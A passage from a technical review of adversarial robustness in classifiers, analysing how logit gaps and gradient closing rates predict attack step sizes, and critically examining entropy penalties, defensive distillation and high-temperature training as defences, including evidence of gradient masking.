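The two-class formulas predict a line like this. When the gradient norm is 1, the eigenvalue is $p(1-p)$. For a peaked output, the negative logarithm of this eigenvalue nearly equals the logit gap. At $p = 0.99$, for example, the negative logarithm is 4.62 and the logit gap is 4.60. The plot can therefore be read as evidence that images with larger logit gaps need larger steps, at least within one network.

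*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes the largest eigenvalue of $F$ as a robustness measure for comparing networks. It describes a region where the model is highly confident as stable and robust, and reports a strong correlation between the measure and vulnerability to attack.

Rescaling the logits changes the eigenvalue but not an input's distance to the boundary. In the two-class example, multiplying the logits by ten lowers the eigenvalue from 0.09 to $3\times10^{-8}$ for the input that started at probability 0.9, and raises it from 0.24 to 1.68 for the input that started at 0.6. By this measure, the first input becomes about three million times less vulnerable and the second seven times more so. A comparison between networks would therefore have to control for the scale of their logits before using the eigenvalue to infer anything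 about the minimum perturbation size.

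## Comparing inputs within one network: the logit gap and the step needed

A trained network gives peaked outputs for some inputs and balanced outputs for others. The class boundaries are the same for all of them, so the question is whether inputs with peaked outputs lie further from a boundary, or at least further in the direction that a single-step attack takes. Cubuk and colleagues argue that the logit gap largely determines the step an attack needs, and that adversarial examples are common because many inputs have small gaps. The claim about step size holds up fairly well within most of the networks that researchers have measured, but the explanation of why adversarial examples are common is much weaker.

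### The linear estimate

Take the single-step attack that moves along the normalised gradient. Let $G$ be the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the logits, and let $e = p - t$ be prediction minus label. The input gradient is then $Ge$, and the attacked input is

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\frac{Ge}{\|Ge\|_2}.$$

A small move $\eta$ changes logit $i$ by about $\nabla_x z_i \cdot \eta$. Doing this for all the logits at once gives

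$$z(x^{adv}) \approx z(x) + \epsilon\,\Gamma, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{G^\top G e}{\|Ge\|_2},$$

where $\Gamma_i$ is the rate at which logit $i$ rises per unit of step size. Number the classes from the largest logit to the smallest, and suppose that class 1 is correct. Class 1 starts with a lead of $z_1 - z_j$ over class $j$, and the attack closes that lead at the rate $\Gamma_j - \Gamma_1$. The two logits meet at

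$$\epsilon_j = \frac{z_1 - z_j}{\Gamma_j - \Gamma_1}.$$

The smallest positive $\epsilon_j$ estimates the size of the perturbation the attack finds. If the closing rate for some class is zero or negative, then by this estimate no step in this direction lets that class overtake the predicted class.

The balance of the predicted probabilities can change the step's direction, and with it the rate at which the step closes the logit gap. In the three-class classifier above, this attack closed the gap of 1 at a rate of 1.054 at temperature 1 and 0.784 at temperature 10 (both in logits before division by the temperature), so it needed a larger step when the output was more balanced.

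Cubuk and colleagues tested the estimate in a network whose logits aren't linear. For every image in the MNIST test set, they compared the estimated step with the step that actually changed the label. The two agreed closely for images that needed small steps and less closely for images that needed larger ones, as one would expect from a formula that uses only the slope at the starting point.

### Replacing the closing rate by its average

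The linear estimate needs the gradient of every logit at every input. Cubuk and colleagues simplify it in two ways. They consider only the second-ranked class, and they replace each input's rates by averages over the dataset, written with angle brackets:

$$\epsilon_{\text{MF}} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\langle\Gamma_2\rangle - \langle\Gamma_1\rangle}.$$

They call this a mean-field estimate, after a method in physics that replaces many varying influences with their average. The denominator is now the same for every input to the network, so the estimate ranks inputs in the same order as their logit gaps, and an input with twice the gap should need a step twice as large.

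The restriction to the second-ranked class is well supported. In more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with a step below 50 (on the 0-to-255 pixel scale), the second-ranked class was the first to overtake the top-ranked class. The reversal in the three-class example, where a balanced output led FGSM to cross the third class's boundary first, therefore seems uncommon in practice. But this percentage covers only successful attacks, and it doesn't measure how much the closing rate varies between inputs.

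The evidence for the averaging is a second plot of the MNIST test set, where Cubuk and colleagues describe the mean-field estimate as still strongly correlated with the measured step. Because the gaps cover a wide range, the correlation over a whole test set can be high even when the closing rate varies considerably. For example, an input with a gap of 10 needs a larger step than one with a gap of 1 unless their closing rates differ by more than a factor of ten, but for gaps of 1.2 and 1, a difference of just over 20% can reverse the order.

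### Why the error grows in proportion to the step

The mean-field estimate also predicts an attack's success rate. If $\bar r$ is the average closing rate, a step of size $\epsilon$ should succeed on every input whose gap is below $\epsilon\bar r$. When $\epsilon$ is small, the success rate therefore depends on how many inputs have almost no gap between their top two logits.

To estimate this number, Cubuk and colleagues treat the $N$ logits as independent draws from one distribution with density $f$ and cumulative distribution $F$. The density of the gap $\Delta$ between the two largest is

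$$P(\Delta) = N(N-1)\int F(r)^{N-2} f(r)\,f(r+\Delta)\,dr,$$

where $r$ is the value of the second-largest logit. As $\Delta$ goes to zero, the integral tends to a positive constant $C$, because nothing in the assumptions keeps the two largest logits apart. The share of inputs with a gap below some small value $g$ is the area under this nearly flat density, about $Cg$. Doubling the step doubles the share of inputs that the attack changes.

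For example, $C$ is 10 when ten logits are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The top two are then within 0.01 of each other in 9.6% of draws, and within 0.02 in 18.3%.

For a class ranked $j$-th, $j-2$ other logits lie between its logit and the top one. The density of its gap $\Delta$ is then proportional to $\Delta^{j-2}$, which goes to zero as $\Delta$ shrinks for every class below second place. In trained networks, Cubuk and colleagues found a roughly flat density for the second-ranked class and increasingly steep ones for lower ranks, though the exponents for the lowest ranks were often not whole numbers. They suggest that correlations between the logits are responsible.

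They then measured adversarial error, which they define as clean accuracy minus adversarial accuracy, and fitted it with a power law $A\epsilon^B$ at small step sizes. Linear growth corresponds to $B = 1$.

| Network and data | Attack | Exponent $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Several ImageNet networks | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Several ImageNet networks | Least likely class | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Randomly sampled networks, MNIST | FGSM | 0.9 to 1.2 |
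| 32-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.99 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | Normalised $L_2$ gradient | 1.1 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | FGSM | 1.2 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | PGD, 20 steps | 1.3 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | Least likely class | 2.3 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST with shuffled labels | FGSM | 1.2 |

In all of Cubuk and colleagues' experiments, the exponent was between 0.9 and 1.3 for FGSM, its $L_2$ version and PGD, and between 1.8 and 2.5 for the attack aimed at the least likely class. The network trained on shuffled labels had memorised its training images, and they attacked it on those images. Its exponent was 1.2, so the pattern doesn't depend on the network having learned anything that generalises.

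The ImageNet fits for FGSM cover steps below 0.2 on the 0-to-255 scale. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so rounding would erase such a step. Even so, a step of 0.2 lowered every ImageNet network's accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points.

An exponent near 1 is only weak support for the mean-field estimate. If the closing rate varied widely between inputs, the gap could be a poor guide to the step that any particular input needs, but the share of inputs changed at size $\epsilon$ would still grow linearly. It would be about $\epsilon$ times the density of near-ties times the average closing rate among them. The exponents do support the claim that near-ties are about as common as they would be if the logits were independent.

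The theory covers attacks that in effect aim at the second-ranked class, so it doesn't predict the larger exponent for the least-likely-class attack. A simple case suggests where that exponent might come from. Suppose all the logit gradients are perpendicular and have equal length $g$, and the top two classes share nearly all the probability. An ordinary $L_2$ gradient step closes the gap between their logits at the rate $\sqrt2\,g$, so the step needed shrinks to zero with the gap. A step towards the least likely class pushes both top logits down, at rates proportional to their probabilities. In a near-tie they fall almost equally fast, so the step needed tends to about $2.4/g$ however small the gap is. The gradients of real networks aren't this symmetrical, so some near-ties will still flip under tiny steps. But if most need larger steps, the error has to start lower and rise faster than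 linearly. This argument doesn't explain why the exponent is close to 2.

### How far the gap predicts the distance to the boundary

A per-input test needs a measured perturbation size for each input and a statistic for how well the logit gap ranks them. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) supply both in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. They call a network margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs, the one with the larger logit gap also has the larger minimum perturbation size. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget $\epsilon$, some threshold on the gap separates the inputs whose predicted class an attacker can change within $\epsilon$ from the rest.

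To see how close real networks come, Ngnawé and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$, the share of input pairs that the two quantities rank in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 1 is perfect consistency, and a $\tau$ of 0.75 means 87.5% of pairs agree (if there are no ties). They estimated minimum perturbation sizes with FAB, a multi-step attack that searches for the nearest boundary point, so the estimates are upper bounds. As a check, they compared the share of correctly classified images whose estimated size exceeded 8/255 with the adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at that budget. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

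| Networks | Number | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$, all but two | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 84% to 91% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$, the two exceptions | 2 | 0.28 and 0.43 | 64% and 72% |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 87% to 93% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 83% to 90% |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 82% to 89% |

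In most of these networks, inputs with larger gaps tend to lie further from a boundary, but the relationship is loose enough to cause errors on single inputs. In a ResNet-18 with a $\tau$ of 0.75, a threshold on the gap that catches 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 also flags 23% of the images that aren't vulnerable. In the network with a $\tau$ of 0.28, such a threshold flags 83% of them, which makes it nearly useless.

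Both exceptions came from training methods designed to increase the distance between training inputs and the boundary. This may be a coincidence, but such methods could weaken the relationship because they can increase an input's distance by lowering its closing rate without changing its gap.

Ngnawé and colleagues also tried correcting for part of the closing rate. Because the last layer of these networks is linear, they could divide each logit difference by the norm of the corresponding difference in last-layer weights. This gives the exact distance to the boundary in the space of the last layer's inputs. Among the 26 CIFAR networks for which they report the comparison, $\tau$ rose by at most 0.04 and in one case fell slightly. Most of the variation in the closing rate must therefore come from the earlier layers, which stretch some regions of the input space more than others. This fits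 their hypothesis that margin consistency occurs when the earlier layers preserve distances up to a common factor, at least in directions perpendicular to the boundary, which amounts to having the same closing rate everywhere.

Training a network to change slowly doesn't guarantee such uniformity. If the closing rate can never exceed $L$, an input with gap $\Delta$ is at least $\Delta/L$ from the boundary, but it may be much further away. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that an input with a smaller gap can therefore lie further from the boundary than one with a larger gap.

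The two weak networks contained at least some of the missing information. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images to predict an input's minimum perturbation size from the features that feed the last layer. Using its predictions raised $\tau$ from 0.28 to 0.57 for one network and from 0.43 to 0.62 for the other.

The same logit gap can also indicate different levels of vulnerability in different networks. In two CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s, the thresholds that catch 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 were 1.20 and 11.04, so a gap of 5 would count as safe in the first network and vulnerable in the second.

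These correlations are for the minimum perturbation size. FGSM takes a single step that may be in a poor direction, so the correlation between the gap and the size it finds could be lower than the values in the table.

### Confidence in ordinarily trained networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested only networks trained for robustness, mostly by adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training data. They remark that minimum perturbation sizes may not be meaningful in fragile networks, where every input lies close to a boundary. Ordinary networks still show a ranking, however. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) used Carlini and Wagner's multi-step $L_2$ attack on the test images of ordinarily trained networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They sorted the images by the perturbation size the attack needed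 and split them into ten equal groups.

Average confidence (the probability of the predicted class) and accuracy both rose with the perturbation size on all three datasets. Averaging over a tenth of a test set hides most of the scatter between individual images, so this result shows the direction of the relationship but gives no figure comparable to $\tau$.

Confidence was also higher than accuracy in every group, and the difference was generally largest for the images that were easiest to attack, although the two were fairly close in ImageNet's most easily attacked group. Easily attacked images thus get less peaked outputs than other images, but still more peaked than their accuracy warrants. Screening for vulnerable inputs by looking for low confidence would therefore miss some of them.

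Qin and colleagues wanted to sort training images by vulnerability too, but note that confidence doesn't work for this because an overfitted network gives nearly all of them a confidence close to 100%. These images can still differ in their distance to the boundary.

The closing rate may depend on how peaked the output is. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) reports a consistent relationship between prediction entropy and the norm of the matrix of logit gradients in two image classifiers and one text classifier, though it concerns privacy and doesn't measure perturbation sizes. It describes low-entropy outputs as belonging to regions with sharper and more brittle boundaries. If peaked outputs do come with steeper logits, the attack closes the gap faster, which offsets some of the protection a larger gap gives. Inputs with peaked outputs would be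 easier to attack only if the closing rate grew faster than the gap, and the results of Qin and colleagues suggest that on average it doesn't.

In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) recorded the probability of each of the ten classes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the norm of the input gradient when that class is the label in the loss. On 99% of the clean images that the network classified correctly, the correct class had the smallest gradient. The factor $1 - p_y$ in the gradient for class $y$ largely accounts for this.

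They then used Carlini and Wagner's attack to move each image just across a boundary. There the top two classes are nearly tied, so $1 - p_y$ is about one half for each of them and close to 1 for the other eight. If only the probabilities mattered, the newly predicted class would have the smallest or second-smallest gradient. It had the smallest in only 1% of cases, and after untargeted attacks the gradients for the original and new classes were larger than those for the other classes. The logits of the top two classes must have been changing fast enough relative to each other to outweigh the factor of two from the probabilities. This relative speed sets the closing rate, and it can't be worked out from the probabilities.

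### Whether small gaps cause the vulnerability

Cubuk and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are common because so many inputs have small logit gaps, not because networks are deep or images have many pixels. Their formula doesn't support this, because the step needed is the gap divided by a closing rate, so a step can be small because the gap is small or because the closing rate is large.

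The number of small logit gaps can't by itself explain how vulnerable a network is. For example, multiplying every logit by ten makes gaps below any given small size about ten times rarer but doesn't move any decision boundary.

Comparing two networks shows how much the closing rate can matter. In *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018) ran a strengthened PGD attack on CIFAR-10 images that a network classified correctly. The attack searched for the most confident wrong answer within a given $L_\infty$ budget (pixel values run from 0 to 1). The researchers wanted to test whether rejecting low-confidence answers would stop the attacks, but their figures can also be used to compare how peaked a network's outputs are with how vulnerable it is.

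| At a budget of 0.010 | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images with confidence of at least 0.99 | 92.6% | 72.6% |
| Images that the attack changed | 99.3% | 11% |
| Images given a wrong class with confidence of at least 0.99 | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The ordinary network had more peaked outputs than the adversarially trained one and was far easier to attack. A confidence of 0.99 means a logit gap of at least 4.6. On most images, the attack closed a gap of at least 4.6 and opened one of the same size in favour of a wrong class, within a perturbation budget of 0.010. The gap closed so quickly as the perturbation grew that its original size made almost no difference to whether the attack succeeded. The adversarially trained network generally had smaller gaps, but the same budget was usually not enough to close them.

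This advantage shrank at larger budgets. At a budget of 0.030, the attack changed the adversarially trained network's prediction for 34.7% of images and gave 16.0% a wrong class with confidence of at least 0.99. A single-step attack might have done worse than PGD on either network.

Near-ties explain why every network, however it was trained, has some inputs that change class at extremely small step sizes, and why the number of such inputs grows in proportion to the step. But they don't explain why an ordinary network changes its prediction on nearly all its inputs at step sizes that people would hardly notice. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that a different mechanism may apply at larger sizes, where the error levels off.

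A direct test of their causal claim would widen the gaps while holding the closing rates fixed. They trained networks with a penalty on prediction entropy, which widened the gaps, but such training can also change the closing rates.

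## Training that makes outputs more peaked

Training that widens the gaps between logits protects an input only if the gaps grow by a larger factor than the rate at which a perturbation closes them. Scaling up all the logits increases both by the same factor, so it doesn't make the input harder to attack.

### The entropy penalty

Cubuk and colleagues tested the idea by adding a multiple of the prediction entropy to the ordinary training loss:

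$$L = J(x, y) - \lambda \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Minimizing $L$ during training favours peaked outputs, and the weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly. The confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues uses the same term with the opposite sign.

The effect is easiest to see with two classes. Let $g$ be the correct class's logit minus the other logit, and let $p$ be the correct class's probability. Then

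$$\frac{dL}{dg} = -(1-p)(1 + \lambda g p).$$

Without the penalty, only the factor $1-p$ remains, and an image with $p = 0.99$ hardly affects training. With $\lambda = 4.5$, the weight that Cubuk and colleagues used on MNIST, the second factor is about 21 for that image, so training keeps widening gaps that are already large. At an exact tie, $g$ is zero and the penalty has no effect.

For a misclassified image, $g$ is negative and the penalty pushes the prediction toward the wrong class. If $\lambda$ is above about 3.6, the penalty outweighs the effect of the label over a range of negative gaps, and training moves images in that range further into the wrong class. At $\lambda = 4.5$, the range is from $-2.17$ to $-0.65$.

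Cubuk and colleagues trained two kinds of MNIST network with the penalty: a convolutional network and one for permutation-invariant MNIST, which ignored the pixels' positions. The penalty raised the accuracy of both under white-box attacks, where the attacker has the network's own gradients. It helped whether or not the network had also trained on attacked images, and other penalty weights gave qualitatively the same result. A wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty weight of 3.0 also improved. Cubuk and colleagues plot all these gains as curves but don't state their size.

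Clean accuracy on permutation-invariant MNIST fell by 0.8%, while the wide ResNet's stayed at 94%. That fits the two-class formula, in which a weight of 4.5, but not 3.0, can push misclassified images the wrong way. But these networks had ten classes and different training data, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

The logit gaps on permutation-invariant MNIST shifted to larger values, as intended. Near-ties became rarer, but their distribution kept the same exponents, so the penalty did not eliminate them. Multiplying every logit by a constant would have changed the gap distribution in the same way, and Cubuk and colleagues don't report how the closing rates changed.

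### Whether masking explains the gain

The penalty did not significantly improve robustness to black-box attacks, which don't use the network's own gradients and are usually transfer attacks. This may be a sign of gradient masking, because decision boundaries that had really moved farther from the inputs should hinder black-box attacks as well. Cubuk and colleagues then searched for more robust architectures.

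However, the masking that peaked outputs usually cause can't explain most of the evidence. Three of the four plots of adversarial accuracy use the single-step attack toward the least likely class. As we saw with the three-class classifier, peaked outputs don't make that attack's gradient vanish, and enlarging the logits can even reduce the size of the perturbation it finds. If the penalty had only enlarged the logits, we would expect accuracy under this attack to stay the same or fall. Accuracy rose, so the penalty probably changed something else.

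The fourth plot shows PGD on permutation-invariant MNIST. PGD normally raises the loss for the correct class. The gradient of that loss vanishes when the outputs are very peaked, so rounding could account for some of the gain in this plot.

It is harder to say what else changed. The boundaries may lie further away, or the network may curve so much near the input that the gradient there points in a poor direction, which is also masking but isn't caused by rounding. The black-box result slightly favours the second explanation. A perturbation that transfers between networks usually must be much larger than the minimum, so this kind of test can miss a modest increase in the minimum size. A long multi-step attack on the difference between two logits would be more informative, but Cubuk and colleagues don't report one.

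Some training methods make outputs more peaked as a side effect. In *SOAR* (2020), some versions of a regulariser meant to make networks robust gave nearly 100% confidence. Average confidence was 98% after ordinary training and 70% after adversarial training. *SOAR* treats such high confidence as a possible sign of gradient masking, because PGD has no usable gradient to follow once confidence is exactly 100%.

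### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence of this kind is defensive distillation. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) train a first network with its logits divided by a temperature $T$. They run this network on the training images at the same temperature and use its probabilities as soft labels. They then train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at temperature $T$. The second network classifies new images at temperature 1.

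Papernot and colleagues expected defensive distillation to make the network less sensitive to its input. If the logits stay fixed, raising the temperature shrinks the derivative of every probability with respect to the input. They supposed that training would store this lower sensitivity in the weights, so that it would remain when the temperature was set back to 1. They presented this as an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

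The test of the defence used an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels at a time. The attack stops when the network predicts a chosen wrong class, and fails once it has changed more than 112 pixels.

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
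| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation at temperature 1 made little difference, so the protection came from the high temperature rather than from the soft labels themselves. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

FGSM also failed against a distilled network. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, used it to attack all 10,000 MNIST test images with a budget of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. Its success rate was 88.03% on an ordinary network and below 1.5% on one distilled at temperature 100.

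Papernot and colleagues also found that distillation made the gradients extremely small. On CIFAR-10, 7,908 of the 10,000 test images had an average gradient below $10^{-40}$ after distillation at temperature 100, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. They took this as evidence of a smoother network. But they computed the gradients in single precision, so for most images the values were at the edge of what that format can represent.

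### Why the attack worked again

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the average $L_1$ norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in a network distilled at temperature 100. During training, softmax receives the logits divided by 100, so the network learns to make them roughly 100 times as large. When the temperature is set back to 1, the logits are no longer divided, and nearly all the probability falls on one class. Carlini and Wagner's longer paper on evaluating robustness adds that, in most cases, the other probabilities round to zero in single precision, and so does the gradient.

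They fixed this by computing the gradient from $\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$, where $T$ is the training temperature. Dividing by $T$ undoes the scaling, so the gradient no longer rounds to zero, and an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original.

With this change and a simpler rule for choosing pixels, the attack on the distilled network produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. The same attack on an ordinary network succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. These results contradict the claim that distillation had made adversarial examples rare, but they don't show that distillation makes a network weaker, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

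An attacker can also leave out softmax. In the longer paper, Carlini and Wagner minimise the largest other logit minus the target class's logit, together with the size of the perturbation. These attacks succeeded 100% of the time on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that even a simple targeted gradient-sign attack succeeds against distilled networks, as expected if the gradient for a wrong class does not vanish when the output is peaked.

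Later surveys accepted the refutation. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that defensive distillation can count as gradient masking, and that its inventors later revised it to address numerical instabilities. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists it as a defence but says it is not enough on its own.

### What distillation changed besides the scale

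Near-zero gradients don't fully explain why distillation works against FGSM. Carlini and Wagner report that FGSM also fails on distilled networks at first because its gradients are almost always zero. But distillation remains effective against FGSM even when the attacker divides the logits by $T$, and they say they can't explain why.

The exception implies that distillation changed more than the scale of the logits. If the distilled network were an ordinary network with all its logits multiplied by $T$, dividing them by $T$ would recover the ordinary network exactly, and FGSM would work as well as before.

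One possibility is that the boundaries moved. The perturbation sizes that Carlini and Wagner's attacks found, for an average target class, allow a rough check:

| Dataset and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled at temperature 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $L_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, $L_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, where perturbation sizes grew by 25% in one norm and 13% in the other. On CIFAR-10 they grew by about 80%, which suggests that the minimum size increased somewhat, although the measured sizes are only upper bounds on it. The CIFAR-10 perturbations were still tiny, at about 6 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

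On distilled MNIST, FGSM with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 succeeded on fewer than 1.5% of images. Carlini and Wagner's attack, aimed at the easiest target class, needed an average $L_\infty$ size of only 0.14. For many images, FGSM therefore missed a perturbation that existed within its budget, so moved boundaries can't explain why it failed.

The balance of the rescaled output might play a small part. The logits had grown about 83-fold, so dividing them by 100 leaves the output slightly more balanced than an ordinary network's, and balance can make FGSM step in a worse direction. But the difference in scale seems too small to make the attack fail on nearly every image. A more plausible cause is that the distilled network's gradient at the input poorly predicts what happens a full step away, though Carlini and Wagner's results don't test this.

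### Raising the training temperature without distillation

More recent methods train at a high temperature without soft labels or a second network. The logits still grow, so an attack at temperature 1 has the same problem as it does with distillation.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, guard against this by recalibrating the network before they attack it. They find the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled validation texts, divide the network's logits by it, and attack the recalibrated network. They then test the original network on the texts the attack produced.

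Recalibration made a large difference even without a raised training temperature. Raina and colleagues normalised the gradients during training to limit the loss of clean accuracy at high temperatures, but this also raised average confidence to 99.96%. A network trained this way at temperature 1 kept 47.2% accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words in a text with similar ones, but only 18.8% after recalibration.

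The main comparison uses DeBERTa, a language model, on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. All attack figures come from recalibrated networks, and ± marks the reported spread.

| Accuracy (%) | Trained at temperature 1 | Trained at temperature 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean texts | 88.56 ± 0.19 | 87.55 ± 0.44 |
| BAE (word changes) | 32.40 ± 0.14 | 35.83 ± 0.84 |
| TextFooler (word changes) | 18.79 ± 0.48 | 26.83 ± 4.57 |
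| PWWS (word changes) | 21.36 ± 1.22 | 31.49 ± 3.07 |
| DeepWordBug (character changes) | 21.11 ± 0.66 | 35.18 ± 4.71 |

Accuracy rose under all four attacks and fell by about one percentage point on clean texts. The spread for TextFooler is more than half as large as the gain, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The high temperature also helped adversarially trained networks, except that a network trained on DeepWordBug's examples scored 36.4% against DeepWordBug instead of 37.4%.

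This is better evidence than the original tests of distillation, because recalibration removes the effect of larger logits. It should do so especially well here because the reviews have only two classes, so temperature doesn't change which candidate edit lowers the correct class's probability most, except through rounding. The search could still go wrong for other reasons. These attacks also search through changes to words or characters, so the result is evidence about how easily a search finds adversarial texts, but little evidence about single gradient steps on images.

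Raina and colleagues suggest that a high training temperature pushes the logits apart, which increases the distance to the class boundary in logit space. That can't be the whole explanation, because larger logits alone would also increase this distance. They leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

A better explanation may be that temperature changes how much each training example affects the weights. With two classes, this effect scales with $1-p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. For an example with a logit gap of 4.6, this factor is only 2% of its value at a tie when the temperature is 1, but 98% when the temperature is 100. At the higher temperature, the network therefore keeps learning from examples it already classifies well. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) similarly note in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* that high temperatures give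 all the examples in a batch similar weight. Such training could move the boundaries as well as enlarge the logits.

Raising the training temperature is useful only up to a point. Raina and colleagues saw accuracy fall at extremely large training temperatures. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences for text classifiers, uses a training temperature of 10. It reports that higher temperatures generally improved robustness, but that a temperature of 20 was slightly worse on SST2, a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment.

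### Training at one temperature and attacking at another

For images, Xuan and colleagues claim a much larger effect. They trained networks at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and attacked them with 20-step PGD and with Carlini and Wagner's attack, both with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They conclude that "attack gradients are not attenuated" because they used the raised temperature only in training and ran every attack at temperature 1.

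That conclusion is mistaken. Defensive distillation also trained at a high temperature and classified at temperature 1, and this was exactly the setting in which the gradients vanished. Dividing the logits by the training temperature is what brought them back. Attacking at temperature 1 therefore doesn't rule out masking, and the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 point strongly towards it:

| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack |
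|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

Both attacks had the same budget, so at a training temperature of 100, PGD missed adversarial perturbations that existed within that budget for at least 57% of the test images. The true adversarial accuracy at this temperature may be far below 37%, because Carlini and Wagner's attack wasn't especially strong in this set-up. At temperature 1, it left 19% of images correctly classified, while PGD left none.

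Between temperatures 10 and 30, accuracy rose by 90 percentage points under PGD but by less than 4 under Carlini and Wagner's attack. A sudden loss of the gradient would produce this pattern, unlike a shift of the decision boundaries. In a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, raising the training temperature from 1 to 100 increased accuracy under PGD from 0% to 87%, while accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack stayed at 32%. On the ResNet-50, accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack roughly doubled, so there may be a smaller real gain in robustness, but the attack is too weak to establish it.

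Xuan and colleagues explain the PGD result differently. In networks trained at high temperatures, the internal representation of an image tends to be about equally far from all the wrong classes. The loss gradient then points towards all of them at once, so PGD has no clear direction to follow. The same effect caused FGSM to step in a poor direction in the three-class classifier when the wrong classes had similar probabilities. This explanation would mean that the minimum perturbation size is still small, which is consistent with their statement that the networks have no such robustness against targeted attacks.

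Direction alone seems unlikely to have such a large effect. Suppose ten classes have perpendicular logit gradients of equal length $g$. If the nine wrong classes share the leftover probability equally, a normalised $L_2$ gradient step closes the correct class's lead over each of them at the rate $1.05g$. A step aimed at one class closes its lead at $1.41g$, so the undirected attack needs a perturbation only 34% larger. Gradients that conflict with one another would widen this gap, but PGD can also correct its direction as soon as one wrong class pulls ahead of the others.

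Xuan and colleagues also plotted the logits before and after PGD. At high training temperatures, the two sets were nearly identical, as we would expect if the attack had no gradient to follow. Rerunning PGD with the logits divided by the training temperature would separate the two explanations, but they don't report doing this.

They also tried a raised temperature in adversarial training, where the effect was much smaller. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.6% at temperature 1 to 49.2% at temperature 70, and clean accuracy fell from 85.7% to 84.3%. They raised the temperature only for the loss on clean images and kept it at 1 for attacked images. At temperature 1, a confident mistake on an attacked image gives a very large loss, which discourages very large logits. Masking by rounding is therefore less likely than in the first experiment, but PGD was the only attack they ran on these networks.

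## Training that makes outputs more balanced

Several defences train the network to keep its probabilities spread out, which is the opposite of what Cubuk and colleagues' penalty does. Researchers have reported that both kinds of training raise accuracy under single-step attacks, so the change in balance can't be the whole explanation. The step an attack needs equals the logit gap divided by the rate at which the gap closes, so a defence that narrows the gap helps only if it reduces that rate by a larger factor.

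### The three losses

Label smoothing changes the training targets. Instead of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, the network trains towards

$$t_i = (1-\alpha)\,y_i + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $y_i$ is the original label and $\alpha$ is the smoothing factor. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others.

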